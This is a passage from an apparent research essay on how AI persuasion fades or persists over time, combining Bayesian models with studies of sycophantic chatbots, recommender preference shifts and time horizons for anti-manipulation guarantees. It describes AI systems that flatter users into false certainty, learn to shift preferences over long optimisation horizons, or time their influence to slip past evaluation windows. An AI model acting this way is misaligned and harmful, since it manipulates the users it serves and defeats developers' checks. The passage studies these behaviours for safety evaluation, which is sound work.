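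This kind of closing should be visible in the comparison group. About 40% of the effect of political conversations with AI systems remained after a month. For the 30-point gap to shrink to the same share, 12 points, the shared evidence would have to be about 5 to 1 in favour of the claim or 20 to 1 against it. The neighbour would then have moved from 50% to 83% in the first case, or to 5% in the second. The comparison group's average could still be unchanged if some people met strong evidence for the claim and others met strong evidence against it. But their answers would then have spread out towards 0 and 100, which a researcher can check.

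In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general result that two people who start with different beliefs and watch the same stream of data forever will come to make the same forecasts about the rest of it, provided neither rules out at the start anything the other considers possible (QuantEcon, *Merging of Opinions*). This condition is called *absolute continuity*. Their forecasts merge in *total variation*, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, proved a game version in which either the forecasts converge or the data discredit at least one forecaster.

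The theorem gives no date by which opinions must merge, and it covers only forecasts of events that people will eventually observe. Two people could agree about every future news report and still disagree about a past event that leaves no further trace. This may help explain why the debunking conversations had such lasting effects, since little new evidence about an old conspiracy theory arrives to make opinions merge. Merging also requires both people to see the same data, which they don't if they choose different newspapers or ask a chatbot that adapts to its user.

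### Why a Bayesian expects no drift

If a person follows Bayes' rule and remembers everything, her present belief equals the average of her possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*, and it means she cannot expect her belief to rise or fall on average.

The resident who is 80% confident is waiting for a second trial run, as reliable as the first. She gives a good result a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A good result would raise her confidence to 94.1%, and a bad one would lower it to 50%. Her expected confidence after the trial is therefore 0.68 × 94.1% + 0.32 × 50%, or 80%, the same as it is now. If she could foresee that her confidence would be 62% next month whatever happened, she would already have a reason to lower it to 62% today. The same applies to a predictable rise. If she expects a leaflet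 she distrusts to convince her in a month, it should convince her now.

The effect on her belief can still shrink predictably when measured against other people's beliefs. Her neighbour, who is at 50%, would go to 80% after a good trial and 20% after a bad one. Since she thinks a good trial is more likely, she expects his belief to average 61%, which would narrow the gap between them from 30 points to 19. He likewise expects her to move towards him, with her belief falling to 72% on average while his stays at 50%.

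A persuasive effect can therefore shrink even if people update perfectly, but it is harder to reconcile perfect updating with recipients of the message generally moving back towards their old opinions. On a single issue, they might move back because later news happened to support their old view. Such chance events should largely average out across the hundreds of issues in the 2025 study of political conversations. If recipients in that study moved back while the comparison group's opinions stayed the same, they had either given the AI system's arguments too much weight at first or forgotten something they once knew.

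### When the fact itself may change

Some claims go out of date. A report in March that the tram project is on budget is a poor guide to its finances in June, so a careful reader should lean on it less as the weeks pass. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the best way to update when a fact has two possible states and switches between them with a fixed probability H at each step:

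Lₙ = ψ(Lₙ₋₁, H) + LLRₙ

ψ(L, H) = L + ln[(1 − H)/H + e^(−L)] − ln[(1 − H)/H + e^L]

L is the log-odds and LLR is the logarithm of the new evidence's likelihood ratio. The first line is the ordinary rule, except that the person replaces yesterday's log-odds with ψ before adding today's evidence. For small H, ψ is slightly closer to zero than yesterday's log-odds. If H is zero, ψ equals yesterday's log-odds and every update is permanent. If H is 0.5, ψ is zero and only today's evidence counts.

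The same step is simpler in probabilities. The project is on budget today if it was yesterday and has not switched, or if it was not and has switched:

new p = (1 − H) × p + H × (1 − p)

With H at 8% a day, a resident at 80% moves to 75.2% overnight, while a neighbour at 50% stays there. The gap between them falls from 30 points to 25.2, or 84% of its former size. In general, without new evidence, any gap between two beliefs is multiplied by 1 − 2H each day, so it decays exponentially. We can use this formula to calculate the rate of change people would have to assume to produce the fading that researchers have measured.

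| Observed fading | H needed per day | Average time between switches |
|---|---|---|
| Half gone after 4 days (presidential advertising in 2000) | 8.0% | 13 days |
| 40% left after 30 days (political conversations with AI systems) | 1.5% | 66 days |
| 86% left after 60 days (debunking conversations, original analysis) | 0.13% | About 2 years |

A rate of 8% a day is believable for questions such as which candidate is ahead in a close race. It is much less believable for whether George W. Bush would make a better president than Al Gore, unless voters thought the right answer changed about every two weeks. A rate of 1.5% might suit the state of a project's budget or a council's majority, but few people would apply it to whether a tax is fair. For past events, the rate should be zero. The debunking results come close to that, but most of the effect of fact-checks disappears within weeks, even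 though they also concern past events.

People may assume the wrong rate. In one of the experiments by Glaze and colleagues, 48 people judged which of two triangles on a screen was the source of a star, while the source switched at a rate that varied from 5% to 95% per trial. They weren't told the rates but adapted to them imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.72 between the true rate and the one their choices implied. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* reports that people assumed a rate of about 12% per trial in one version of a task and 19% in another, when the true rates were 8% and 17% in different blocks of trials. This gives some reason to think that assumed rates depend on more than how often things change. But people made these guesses about shapes and signals within seconds or minutes, so the results can't show what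 rate a voter assumes for a candidate's merits.

The model also has trouble explaining where beliefs return to. If the project is as likely to go over budget as to recover, everyone's belief drifts towards 50%. A sceptical resident whom a message moved from 20% to 50% would stay there, and the effect would disappear because equally sceptical people in the comparison group rose to 50% too. Normally, when persuasion wears off, recipients return to their original beliefs. The model can reproduce this pattern with unequal switching rates, because beliefs drift towards a lower figure if the project goes over budget more easily than it recovers. But each person would then need switching rates that happened to match her starting opinion.

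*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) builds in a return to the starting opinion. Its simulated agents, which run on language models, store evidence for and against a position as two running counts. Whenever an agent hears a new statement, it keeps 70% of the evidence it had gathered beyond its starting counts and then adds the new item. This forgetting lets disagreements last in simulated populations that would otherwise always end in consensus. The rule is a modelling convenience and offers no evidence about people. Forgetting also depends on how many statements an agent hears, not on elapsed time, so an agent that heard nothing for a month would forget nothing.

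Finally, a single value of H produces the same half-life at every stage. That does not fit the newspaper opinion pieces, which had about half of their effect left at both 10 and 30 days. A model in which some people expect the facts to change and others don't would fit better, but one in which some people forget and others remember would fit just as well.

### When memory is imperfect

The other way to loosen the rule is to let information get lost. *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2024) models a person who makes the best possible use of a limited memory. Earlier economic models of limited attention had assumed that people could freely recall their own past thoughts. This model limits what the person can carry from one period to the next, and an earlier version of the paper measures the limit with Shannon's *mutual information*, the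 amount that one quantity reveals about another. Because her record of the past is noisy, she relies more on recent news than a person with perfect memory would. Her forecasts also vary at random, and their average has a bias that keeps fluctuating and never settles at zero.

A cruder example shows how this produces fading. The resident hears about the good trial, and her belief rises from 50% to 80%. A month later she has a 40% chance of remembering the trial, and if she doesn't, her belief returns to 50%. Among many such residents, the average belief would be 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50, or 62%, so 40% of the original effect would remain, even though nobody had changed her mind about what the trial meant.

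She could even foresee this on the day she reads about the trial, believing the claim at 80% while expecting to believe it at only 62%, on average, next month. She can still be rational, because the martingale property holds only for someone who never loses information. But she has no reason to lower her belief today, and if the question matters to her, she should write the result down.

If people forget good and bad results equally often, the residents who heard about a bad trial drift up from 20% to 38%, while those who heard about a good one drift down from 80% to 62%. The average over both groups stays at 50%. A study that follows only one message measures only one of these shifts.

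### Statistics and stories after one day

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, measured how much a change in belief fades when the facts stay the same and no new information arrives. After a day, the effect of statistics on beliefs had fallen by 73% and the effect of stories by 32%.

In the baseline experiment of a 2022 working paper by Graeber and colleagues, 985 people guessed whether a randomly chosen review of an imaginary product was positive. For one product they read a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 selected reviews were positive. For another they read a story, which gave a single review and six or seven sentences about the customer's experience, such as a restaurant visit with stale fish and a rude waiter. For a third they got no information. They guessed immediately and again the next day, and could win $30. They knew in advance that the information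 would matter the next day.

| | Effect at once | Effect after a day | Recalled whether it was a story or statistic, and positive or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 61% |

A changing fact cannot explain these results. The reviews were a fixed set, and the fact would need to switch at a rate of about 36% a day to remove 73% of an effect in that time. Stories and statistics about the same kind of product would also need different rates. The crude memory example fits the results much better. If people who remember the information keep its full effect and everyone else returns to 50%, the share of the effect that remains should equal the share of people who remember. For statistics, both shares were 27%. For stories they were close, with 68% of the effect remaining and 61% of people remembering.

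The difference between stories and statistics almost vanished among people who correctly recalled what they had read. Stories therefore lasted longer because people recalled them more often, not because they were more convincing once recalled. Only about 1% of participants mentioned the guess they had made the day before, so many seem to have formed a new judgement from what they remembered instead of recalling their earlier one.

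In a summary for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the researchers attribute the difference to interference. One set of review counts looks much like another, so memories of the other products make it harder to recall, while a story about stale sushi is distinctive. Their further experiments support this. The gap between stories and statistics widened as people saw more products, and stories lost some of their advantage when they resembled each other. Asking people to imagine a typical review while they read a statistic did not change their first guess, but it helped the statistic's effect last.

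The participants formed these beliefs about imaginary products a few minutes after first hearing of them. Few had any other reason to hold an opinion, or a stored conclusion to rely on. Beliefs about a person's own city or government may therefore fade much more slowly. The experiment is strong evidence that forgetting alone can cause fading, but weaker evidence that it causes most fading elsewhere.

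### Persuasion that works on memory

A persuader who understands this could try to influence what people remember instead of giving them new evidence. In *Memory Manipulation*, Leung (2026) considers a Bayesian target who knows about the manipulation. The target's log-odds consist of the sum of the log likelihood ratios she recalls and a correction for what she has probably forgotten.

In the simplest case, each resident has seen one report of a trial run, good or bad. Without a campaign, she would have a 55% chance of recalling it. A campaign full of images of happy passengers raises the chance of recalling a good trial to 90% and lowers the chance of recalling a bad one to 20%.

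| What she recalls | Belief without the campaign | Belief with it | Share of residents without it | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good trial | 80% | 80% | 27.5% | 45% |
| A bad trial | 20% | 20% | 27.5% | 10% |
| Nothing | 50% | 27% | 45% | 45% |

The campaign backfires on residents who recall nothing, because they reason that it would probably have reminded them of the trial if the trial had gone well. The average belief is 50% with or without the campaign, and Leung proves that any such manipulation leaves the average unchanged. But the campaign does change the distribution of beliefs. More people end up strongly in favour of the tram, which matters if, say, only people with a belief above 75% will vote for it.

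Someone with many memories can end up almost certain of something false. Suppose the tram would not shorten journeys, and a resident has come across 1,000 trials, 200 good and 800 bad. With the campaign, she recalls about 180 good ones and 160 bad ones, so the trials she remembers support the tram. How much she corrects for this depends on how many trials she thinks she has forgotten, and under Leung's main assumptions that number grows more slowly than the number she recalls. This result holds only if she doesn't know how many trials she has seen. If she knew there had been 1,000, she could detect the campaign from the 660 missing ones.

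Few people make such calculations. If someone made no correction, her belief would move towards whatever the campaign helped her recall, and the average belief would also rise. Leung's model is best read as showing which harms remain even when people correct for manipulation as well as their memories allow.

### A Bayesian sleeper effect

Imperfect memory can also make persuasion grow. If a person remembers an argument but forgets the reason to distrust its source, Bayes' rule can raise her belief in the argument's conclusion without new evidence. How much it rises depends on how well she allows for what she has forgotten.

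A resident reads in a leaflet that the tram's trial run went well. An independent engineer would report this 80% of the time if the tram would shorten journeys and 20% of the time if not. The tram company would report it either way. If she starts out 50% confident that the tram would shorten journeys, the claim raises her to 80% if it comes from the engineer (a likelihood ratio of 4) and leaves her at 50% if it comes from the company (a ratio of 1). A month later she remembers the claim but not who made it.

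If she treats the claim as coming from a reliable source, her belief rises to 80%, and a message that had no effect at first now has its full effect. A more careful resident remembers that such leaflets come equally often from engineers and from the company. The chance of reading the claim is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1, or 90%, if the tram would shorten journeys, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1, or 60%, if it would not. The ratio of these chances is 1.5, so her belief rises to 60%.

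The most careful resident also knows which sources she tends to forget. Suppose she would remember the source 80% of the time if it were an engineer, but only 40% of the time if it were the company. Forgetting the source is then evidence that the company wrote the leaflet, and her belief is 54%.

| Source she has forgotten | Belief on reading | Takes the claim at face value | Allows for an unknown source | Also allows for which sources she forgets |
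|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 80% | 80% | 60% | 54% |
| Tram company | 50% | 80% | 60% | 54% |

A Bayesian who forgets the source therefore shows a sleeper effect, though a smaller one if she knows that she forgets. The martingale property holds again in the column for an unknown source. The company always makes the claim and engineers make it half the time, so two thirds of the leaflets that contain it come from the company. The average belief on reading is therefore two thirds of 50 plus one third of 80, which is 60%. The average is the same a month later because the rise in belief among readers of the company's leaflets offsets the fall among readers of the engineers' leaflets.

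Hovland and Weiss's results roughly fit this pattern. Over four weeks the trusted sources lost influence and the distrusted ones gained it, while the average of the two barely changed, from 14.8 to 13.1 on their measure. In the later studies that Kumkale and Albarracín pooled, however, agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by more than twice as much as agreement with discounted messages rose. People in those studies were presumably forgetting the arguments as well as the sources, as differential decay predicts.

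The resident can avoid the effect entirely if she anticipates it and acts while reading. She can store her conclusion, that the leaflet gave her no reason to change her mind, and later consult that instead of the claim. This is online judgement, and it doesn't require her to remember the source. If she stores only the claim, knowing that she will forget its source does not fully protect her. She can foresee on the first day that her belief will rise to 54% or 60% and think the rise unjustified, but a month later that belief will be the best she can form from what she still remembers.

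The Bayesian account does not explain one of the main experimental findings, that delayed growth in persuasion appeared mostly when the discounting cue came after the message. Bayes' rule gives the same belief whichever comes first, so the order can matter only if it affects what people store in memory. Explaining that effect requires a psychological theory of memory.

### AI systems and users who forget nothing

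Recent formal work on AI influence mostly uses the simple rule, in which every update is permanent. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who discusses a claim with a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round the user states an opinion, and the chatbot either reports a random piece of true evidence or, with a probability that the researchers varied, picks whatever best supports that opinion. The second kind of reply is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

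The user started at 50%, and the researchers counted how often she became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This happened in half of the conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic and free to invent evidence. It happened less often when the chatbot was limited to true statements, but it still happened because the chatbot could choose which truths to mention. Users who suspected sycophancy made this error much less often, but they still made it more often with a somewhat sycophantic chatbot than with an impartial one.

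The martingale property limits that last result. If the claim is true and the user is right about how the chatbot behaves, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure that the claim is false is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she thought possible. The high rates among unsuspecting users therefore come from their mistaken trust, not from Bayes' rule.

They also depend on updates being permanent. In the simulation, each reply has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for an unsuspecting user, so 12 supportive replies in a row raise her belief from 50% to over 99%, whether they arrive in an hour or over a year. If she gets one such reply a day and allows for the possibility that the fact may change over time, her belief levels off.

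| Switching chance per day | Highest belief with one supportive reply a day |
|---|---|
| 0 | Passes 99% on day 12 and keeps rising |
| 1.5% | 97% |
| 8% | 86% |

If persuasion fades at the rates seen in political research, occasional flattery would not produce near-certainty in this model, but one long conversation in an evening still could. Chandra and colleagues motivate their work with cases of people who spent weeks in extended conversations, which left little time for the effects to fade.

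Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a related result in a different way. In their model, a user names the hypothesis she currently favours, and the chatbot generates examples as if that hypothesis were true. She mistakes these examples for independent evidence. The average probability that many users give to each hypothesis never changes, because each user gets confirmation of whatever she named. But each user grows more certain without getting any closer to the truth.

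They tested this with 557 people who tried to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 over three rounds with a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Only 5.9% found it with the ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, compared with 29.5% of those who got random examples that fitted the rule. The ordinary version also raised people's confidence about as much as a version told to confirm their guesses. The median participant took about five minutes, so it is unknown whether the unearned confidence would have lasted until the next day. A study of average opinion could have missed the effect, because the users did not all move in the same direction.

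*The Confidence Game* (2026) models an AI system that may be honest or strategic. The system reports how confident it is about each task, and the user decides how much to rely on it based on its record. Past events affect the user only through her current belief about the system, so a month without contact would not change her trust. This simplifies the mathematics, but someone who forgot a few of the system's failures during that month would trust it more afterwards, much as a reader who forgets that a message came from an unreliable source trusts the message more.

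### What would tell the models apart

The models make different predictions about what happens after a message, although all of them use Bayes' rule.

| Model | Delay without news | Exact reminder of the message | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fact, perfect memory | No change | No effect | Can close the gap in points but not in log-odds |
| Fact that may change | Exponential fading | No effect, because the news is still old | Counts for more than old evidence |
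| Forgotten message | Fades as fewer people recall it | Restores the effect | Similar messages can make the first one harder to recall |
| Forgotten source | Trusted message falls, distrusted one rises | Reminder of the source restores the first difference | Same as for a fixed fact |

The reminder experiments favour the models with forgetting, because a perfect Bayesian would ignore a reminder of information she had already counted. But a reminder can also persuade as a new message, and people may count a repeated message twice. If a reminder only reverses forgetting, it should bring the resident back to 80% but no higher, whereas double counting could take her past 80%, towards the 94% she would reach after a second independent trial.

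A sharper test would use two claims about the tram, one that cannot go out of date (last May's trial went well) and one that can (the project is on budget this month). A month later, half the participants would reread the original message, with its date, just before answering. If people discount old news, the effect should fade only for the budget claim, and rereading the message should not restore it. If they forget, both effects should fade and rereading should restore both.

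Neither explanation covers people who remember a message and have no reason to think the facts have changed, but no longer agree with it. Some viewers of the television advertisements on policy issues were in this position. A Bayesian who still had the evidence would still hold the belief. The facts these viewers remembered may never have mattered much to their support for the policy, or part of the measured effect may have been a passing mood or politeness rather than a change of belief.

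## The time horizon of a guarantee against manipulation

In Bayesian models, a change in belief can last permanently, fade or grow, depending on the assumptions. A developer therefore cannot determine from theory alone how long a guarantee against manipulation needs to hold. The developer has to choose a *horizon*, the period after an interaction that the guarantee covers.

In one of the largest evaluations so far, Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and choices in a single session and didn't say how long the results should hold, although Google used the same method for the manipulation results it published with Gemini 3 Pro. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) criticise safety research for concentrating on manipulation visible within one session, when persuasion spread thinly over many sessions is harder to detect. They call for longer studies but don't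 propose a length. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models optimised for users' well-being, warns that a model can do well in standard tests and still change beliefs and habits through repeated small nudges.

### Five forms of guarantee

A guarantee can limit a system's influence at different times. In the table, E(t) is the persuasive effect t days after the interaction, L is the limit and T is the horizon. P is the share of people who make a certain choice after using the system, and P₀ is the share who would make that choice in the reference condition.

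| Guarantee | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate bound | size of E(0) ≤ L | The effect is within the limit straight after the interaction |
| Fixed-date bound | size of E(30) ≤ L | The effect is within the limit on one later day, here day 30 |
| Continuous bound | size of E(t) ≤ L for every t from 0 to T | The effect never exceeds the limit before the horizon |
| Decision bound | size of (P − P₀) ≤ L | The system changes how many people vote or buy a certain way by no more than the limit |
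| Total bound | size of E(t), added up from day 0 to day T, ≤ B | The effect stays within a budget over the whole period |

A bound on immediate effects is the easiest to test, because no participants have dropped out yet. If effects only shrink over time, the bound also holds at every later date. But it doesn't cover influence that grows after the test or builds up over many conversations.

A fixed-date bound suits cases where the concern is people's lasting beliefs, since the effects of politeness and passing moods will have worn off by then. But it doesn't limit any effects before that date, including influence that lasts only until polling day.

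The continuous bound makes most sense when nobody knows when people will act. For example, someone who has asked a chatbot about her pension could move her savings on any day of the following year. However, the bound does not cover effects after the horizon, and it can be too strict about brief ones. A system would violate it by shifting someone's view by 8 points for an hour, until she read the other side of the argument.

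For an election or a house purchase, a decision bound is the best choice because it limits the outcome that people care about. A limit on beliefs is no substitute, because beliefs and decisions can change by different amounts. In the health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants compared two invented food supplements. Talking to the AI system instead of reading information cards made a detectable difference to their beliefs, but not to whether they gave up bonus money for a trial or asked to consult an adviser. Conversely, a belief shift of only 2 points can change the choice of everyone who was within 2 points of deciding differently. However, a decision bound does not cover any decision that the developer did not think to list.

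The total bound counts *point-days*, so an effect of 10 points for three days uses up 30, as does 1 point for 30 days. This works well when harm builds up over time, as when a false belief about a medicine makes someone skip a tablet every day, but badly when timing matters. An effect of 20 points for two days comes to 40 point-days, while 1 point for two months comes to about 60, but the shorter effect would matter far more if people voted on one of those two days.

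### The continuous bound in temporal logic

Engineers who check the software in machines have a notation for requirements like the continuous bound. *Signal temporal logic* describes how a measured quantity must behave over time. In the version that *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) sets out, □[a,b] ("always") means that a condition holds throughout the interval from a to b, and ◇[a,b] ("eventually") means that it holds at least once in that interval. The continuous bound becomes:

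□[0,T] (size of E(t) ≤ L)

Replacing □ with ◇ gives a much weaker promise, because an effect that began at 20 points would only have to dip within the limit once. Combining the two operators can express a promise that persuasion wears off:

◇[0,30] □[0,335] (size of E(t) ≤ L)

This means that the effect comes within the limit at some point in the first 30 days and then stays there for 335 days. A developer could use this form for a system that openly argues for a position.

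The notation also shows how much data is needed to check a promise. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) defines the *bound* of a formula as the largest sum of its nested upper time limits. A record of that length is always enough to decide whether the formula holds. For the formula above, the bound is 30 + 335, or 365 days. If a developer promises that the effect of every conversation during a year of use will stay within the limit for 30 days, the bound is 365 + 30, or 395 days.

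Even an exactly worded guarantee can be hard to check. E(t) is a difference between two groups of people, so it can't be read from any one user's chat history the way a monitor in a car can read the distance to the vehicle ahead. *Technical Report* (2020) describes a stricter standard, *verified monitoring*, which means checking whether a property holds for every course a system could take. For persuasion, that would mean covering every user and every conversation, but a survey supports only a claim about averages.

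Surveys also don't measure the effect between survey dates. Suppose a developer surveys people every 10 days and knows that the effect can't change by more than 0.2 points a day. Between two surveys, the effect could rise up to 1 point above the higher of the two readings, so the readings would have to stay at least 1 point below the limit to guarantee that the effect never exceeds it. Without a known maximum rate of change, no number of surveys can show that the effect stayed within the limit the whole time.

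### What two surveys imply about the following year

Many follow-up studies measure an effect twice, immediately and about a month later. Any claim about a later date then depends on the assumed shape of the decay. For example, a conversation might move people by 10 points, with 4 points left on day 30. These round numbers are close to the one-month results for political conversations with AI systems.

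| Assumed shape | Day 90 | Day 365 | When the effect falls below 1 point | Total over the year, in point-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.6 | 0.0001 | Day 76 | 330 |
| Power law in 1 + t | 3.0 | 2.1 | After about 15 years | 1,020 |
| Lasting remainder of 4 points | 4.0 | 4.0 | Never | 1,500 |

The exponential curve loses 60% of the remaining effect every 30 days, and a year contains about 12 such periods. For the power law, 31^(−d) must equal 0.4, so d is about 0.27 and the effect after a year is 10 × 366^(−0.27), or about 2.1 points. In the last row, the other 6 points have a half-life of four days, so they are almost gone by day 30.

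The same two measurements therefore support opposite conclusions about a promise of "no more than 1 point after a year". Sampling error widens the range further. If the true effect on day 30 could be from 3 to 5 points, the power law alone gives 1.3 to 3.0 points after a year.

A third survey would help, especially a late one, because the power law and the lasting remainder are only 1 point apart by day 90 but 1.9 points apart by day 365. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and a researcher compares a group that had the conversation with one that did not. For an 80% chance of telling the two curves apart, she would need about 9,800 people in each group at day 90 but only about 2,600 at day 365. (Adjusting for people's opinions before the conversation would lower both numbers.) However, it is harder to find the same people again for the later survey. If a developer's last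 survey was on day 30, its guarantee can honestly extend only to 30 days, unless it also names the curve it relies on.

### When the conversations continue

People who use a chatbot every week meet its next argument before the last one has worn off. As a second illustration, suppose each weekly conversation adds 2 points and a share r of any effect survives from one week to the next. Just after the latest conversation, the total is:

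2 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …), which approaches 2 / (1 − r)

With a half-life of four days, r is 0.30 and the total levels off near 2.8 points. If 40% of the effect remains after 30 days and the decay is exponential, r is 0.81 and the total levels off near 10.4 points. Under a power law, r is not constant, but the effects can be added up in the same way.

| How each effect fades | After 4 conversations | After 52 conversations | Highest level |
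|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of four days | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Exponential, 40% left after 30 days | 6.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Power law, 40% left after 30 days | 5.0 | 30 | None |
| Permanent | 8.0 | 104 | None |

The figure of 104 is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100, so the effects of successive conversations cannot keep adding up indefinitely. Later conversations may add less because the person already agrees, or more because she has come to trust the system. Researchers have not yet measured which happens.

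Even so, the illustration shows how a limit on each conversation can fail to limit the total effect of a relationship, which is the danger that Oberman's model of an adviser describes. Every conversation in the table would pass a limit of 5 points. If effects decay exponentially and 40% of each remains after 30 days, a developer who wanted to keep the total at 5 points would have to hold each weekly conversation to 0.96 points, or each daily one to 0.15 points, which few experiments could measure.

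A guarantee for regular users therefore has to state a rate of use as well as a time horizon. If each conversation still added 2 points, ten in one evening would add nearly 20 points under any of these curves, because the effects would have little time to fade. Mitchell and colleagues similarly point out that a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be curious, while ten mentions over ten weekly conversations may show a worsening problem, although the amount of text is similar.

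The randomised trials of repeated chatbot use that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted between 3 and 12 weeks and mostly studied outcomes such as loneliness and dependence. A four-week trial of persuasion would be too short for the case in the second row of the table. It would measure an effect of 6 points, but the effect would eventually level off at 10.4 points, and reaching 90% of that level would take 11 weekly conversations.

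### Whether permanence is a safe assumption

Since the speed of fading is uncertain, a cautious developer might assume that no effect ever fades. An effect measured immediately would then serve as the upper limit for all later dates. If effects do shrink, this assumption is safe, but it can greatly overestimate them. In the weekly example with a half-life of four days, it would give a total of 104 points after a year instead of 2.8.

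The assumption fails if the effect grows. In a third illustration, the leaflet ends with a note that at first cancels its 8-point effect on support for the tram but wears off faster than the leaflet does. With a limit of 3 points, the leaflet would pass a test on the first day, but its effect would exceed the limit from about the end of the first week until the middle of the ninth. A developer who tested only on the first day and after 12 weeks would see two passes, while a resident who voted in week 3 would do so when the effect was near its peak. An AI system could produce the same pattern by arguing forcefully and ending with a reminder that it may be wrong.

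As a partial remedy, the developer can test the leaflet without the note and treat that effect as permanent. As long as the note only subtracts from the leaflet's effect, the net effect can never exceed the leaflet's own 8 points. But the tester has to know which part of a message is reducing its effect. In the experiments by Albarracín and colleagues, it was the weak arguments of a trusted speaker, and an AI conversation may not divide neatly into an argument and a reason to doubt it.

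Assuming that persuasion is permanent also doesn't protect people from decisions they can't undo. In the finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants divided an imaginary sum between two invented funds and then learned that their allocation was locked. With real money, they would be stuck with that allocation even if the system's influence on their opinion halved every two days. Limiting the change in belief to 3 points does not limit the loss on the investment, however long the change lasts. The decision can also reshape later beliefs. Someone who buys into a fund may start reading its newsletter and become more convinced than the original conversation made her.

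The third problem is that the assumption may rule out useful information. A permanent limit of 5 points would prevent an AI system from telling the resident about the tram's successful trial run, even though an accurate report should permanently raise her confidence by 30 points.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how hard this is to avoid. They model a person whose preferences change over time, partly because of what an AI system does, and compare eight definitions of what the system should aim for. One definition forbids influence altogether: her preferences must develop as they would have if the system had done nothing. In most of their examples, the system can meet this requirement only by doing nothing. They also propose a milder rule, which allows influence only if the result is at least as good as inaction,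 judged by every preference she might come to have. In some examples this too leaves only inaction. They point out that influence is the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

The examples are deliberately tiny, so they do not show how often a real system would face this choice, but they do show that a strict limit on influence has its own drawback. Using accurate information as the reference condition would reduce that drawback, because the system could then report the trial run freely.

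### The period over which a system plans

A guarantee's horizon can be shorter than the system's *optimisation horizon*, which is how far ahead training rewards the system for planning. If training rewards a system for results over six months and the guarantee covers 30 days, the system may learn to influence people in ways that take effect only after the guarantee has ended.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist but would enjoy conspiracy content if he became one. The system loses 100 points of reward the first time it shows him such content and gains 100 each time after that. It breaks even over two steps and comes out ahead over three or more. They prove that, in a simple class of cases, influencing a person is always worthwhile for the system over a long enough horizon if the person yields more reward on average once influenced.

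Shortening the optimisation horizon doesn't solve the problem of manipulation. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that optimises only for the next step will always choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people, so developers are left to measure the influence itself.

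### A reference condition that moves forward in time

Over a long horizon, the reference condition has to reflect how the person would have changed without the system. Comparing her current opinion with her starting one can hide the system's influence as well as exaggerate it. Suppose news of cost overruns lowers support for the tram by 6 points among people who do not use an AI system, while support among regular users stays the same because their system keeps downplaying the overruns. A comparison with the users' starting opinions would show no influence, even though the system prevented a 6-point drop.

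*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) makes both kinds of comparison in a simulation of a recommender system, which chooses the items people see, as on a video site. The paper compares the preferences the system produces with users' initial preferences and with those they would have had after "natural preference shifts", the changes that would have occurred if they had seen random items. For each comparison, it adds up over time how much less users would have valued the chosen items if they had held the initial or natural preferences instead. This sum resembles a total bound, except that gains and losses can cancel out.

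Each simulated user took ten steps. A recommender trained only for long-term engagement pushed users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable, and away from the preferences they would have developed if shown random items. The researchers then trained another version to score well on both comparisons as well as on engagement.

| Items valued by | Trained for engagement only | Also trained to avoid shifts |
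|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences under that recommender | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The version trained to avoid shifts gave up some engagement but chose items that users would still have valued if the recommender had not changed their preferences. These users followed rules that the researchers had written, in a setting designed so that manipulation would be rewarded, so the results demonstrate a method but provide little evidence about real people. Showing users random items is also an odd way to represent life without a recommender. The researchers would rather have known how preferences develop in someone who can see and consider everything available, but nobody can collect such data.

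For an AI system that people talk to repeatedly, the developer must also decide how far back the reference condition begins. The effect of one more conversation is the difference from someone who has had all the earlier ones but not the latest one, while the effect of the whole relationship is the difference from someone who never started. In the weekly example with a final level of 10.4 points, the first effect is 2 points and the second is 10.4, and readers could mistake a guarantee about the first for a guarantee about the second.

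A long study also makes the comparison harder to preserve, because people in the comparison group may start using the same system or a rival. If half of them used the same system and their views moved as much as those of the people assigned to it, a 6-point effect would look like a 3-point effect, and a researcher could mistake the difference for fading. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to define a system's "inaction", and recommend more caution about influence in those cases.

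### What European law covers

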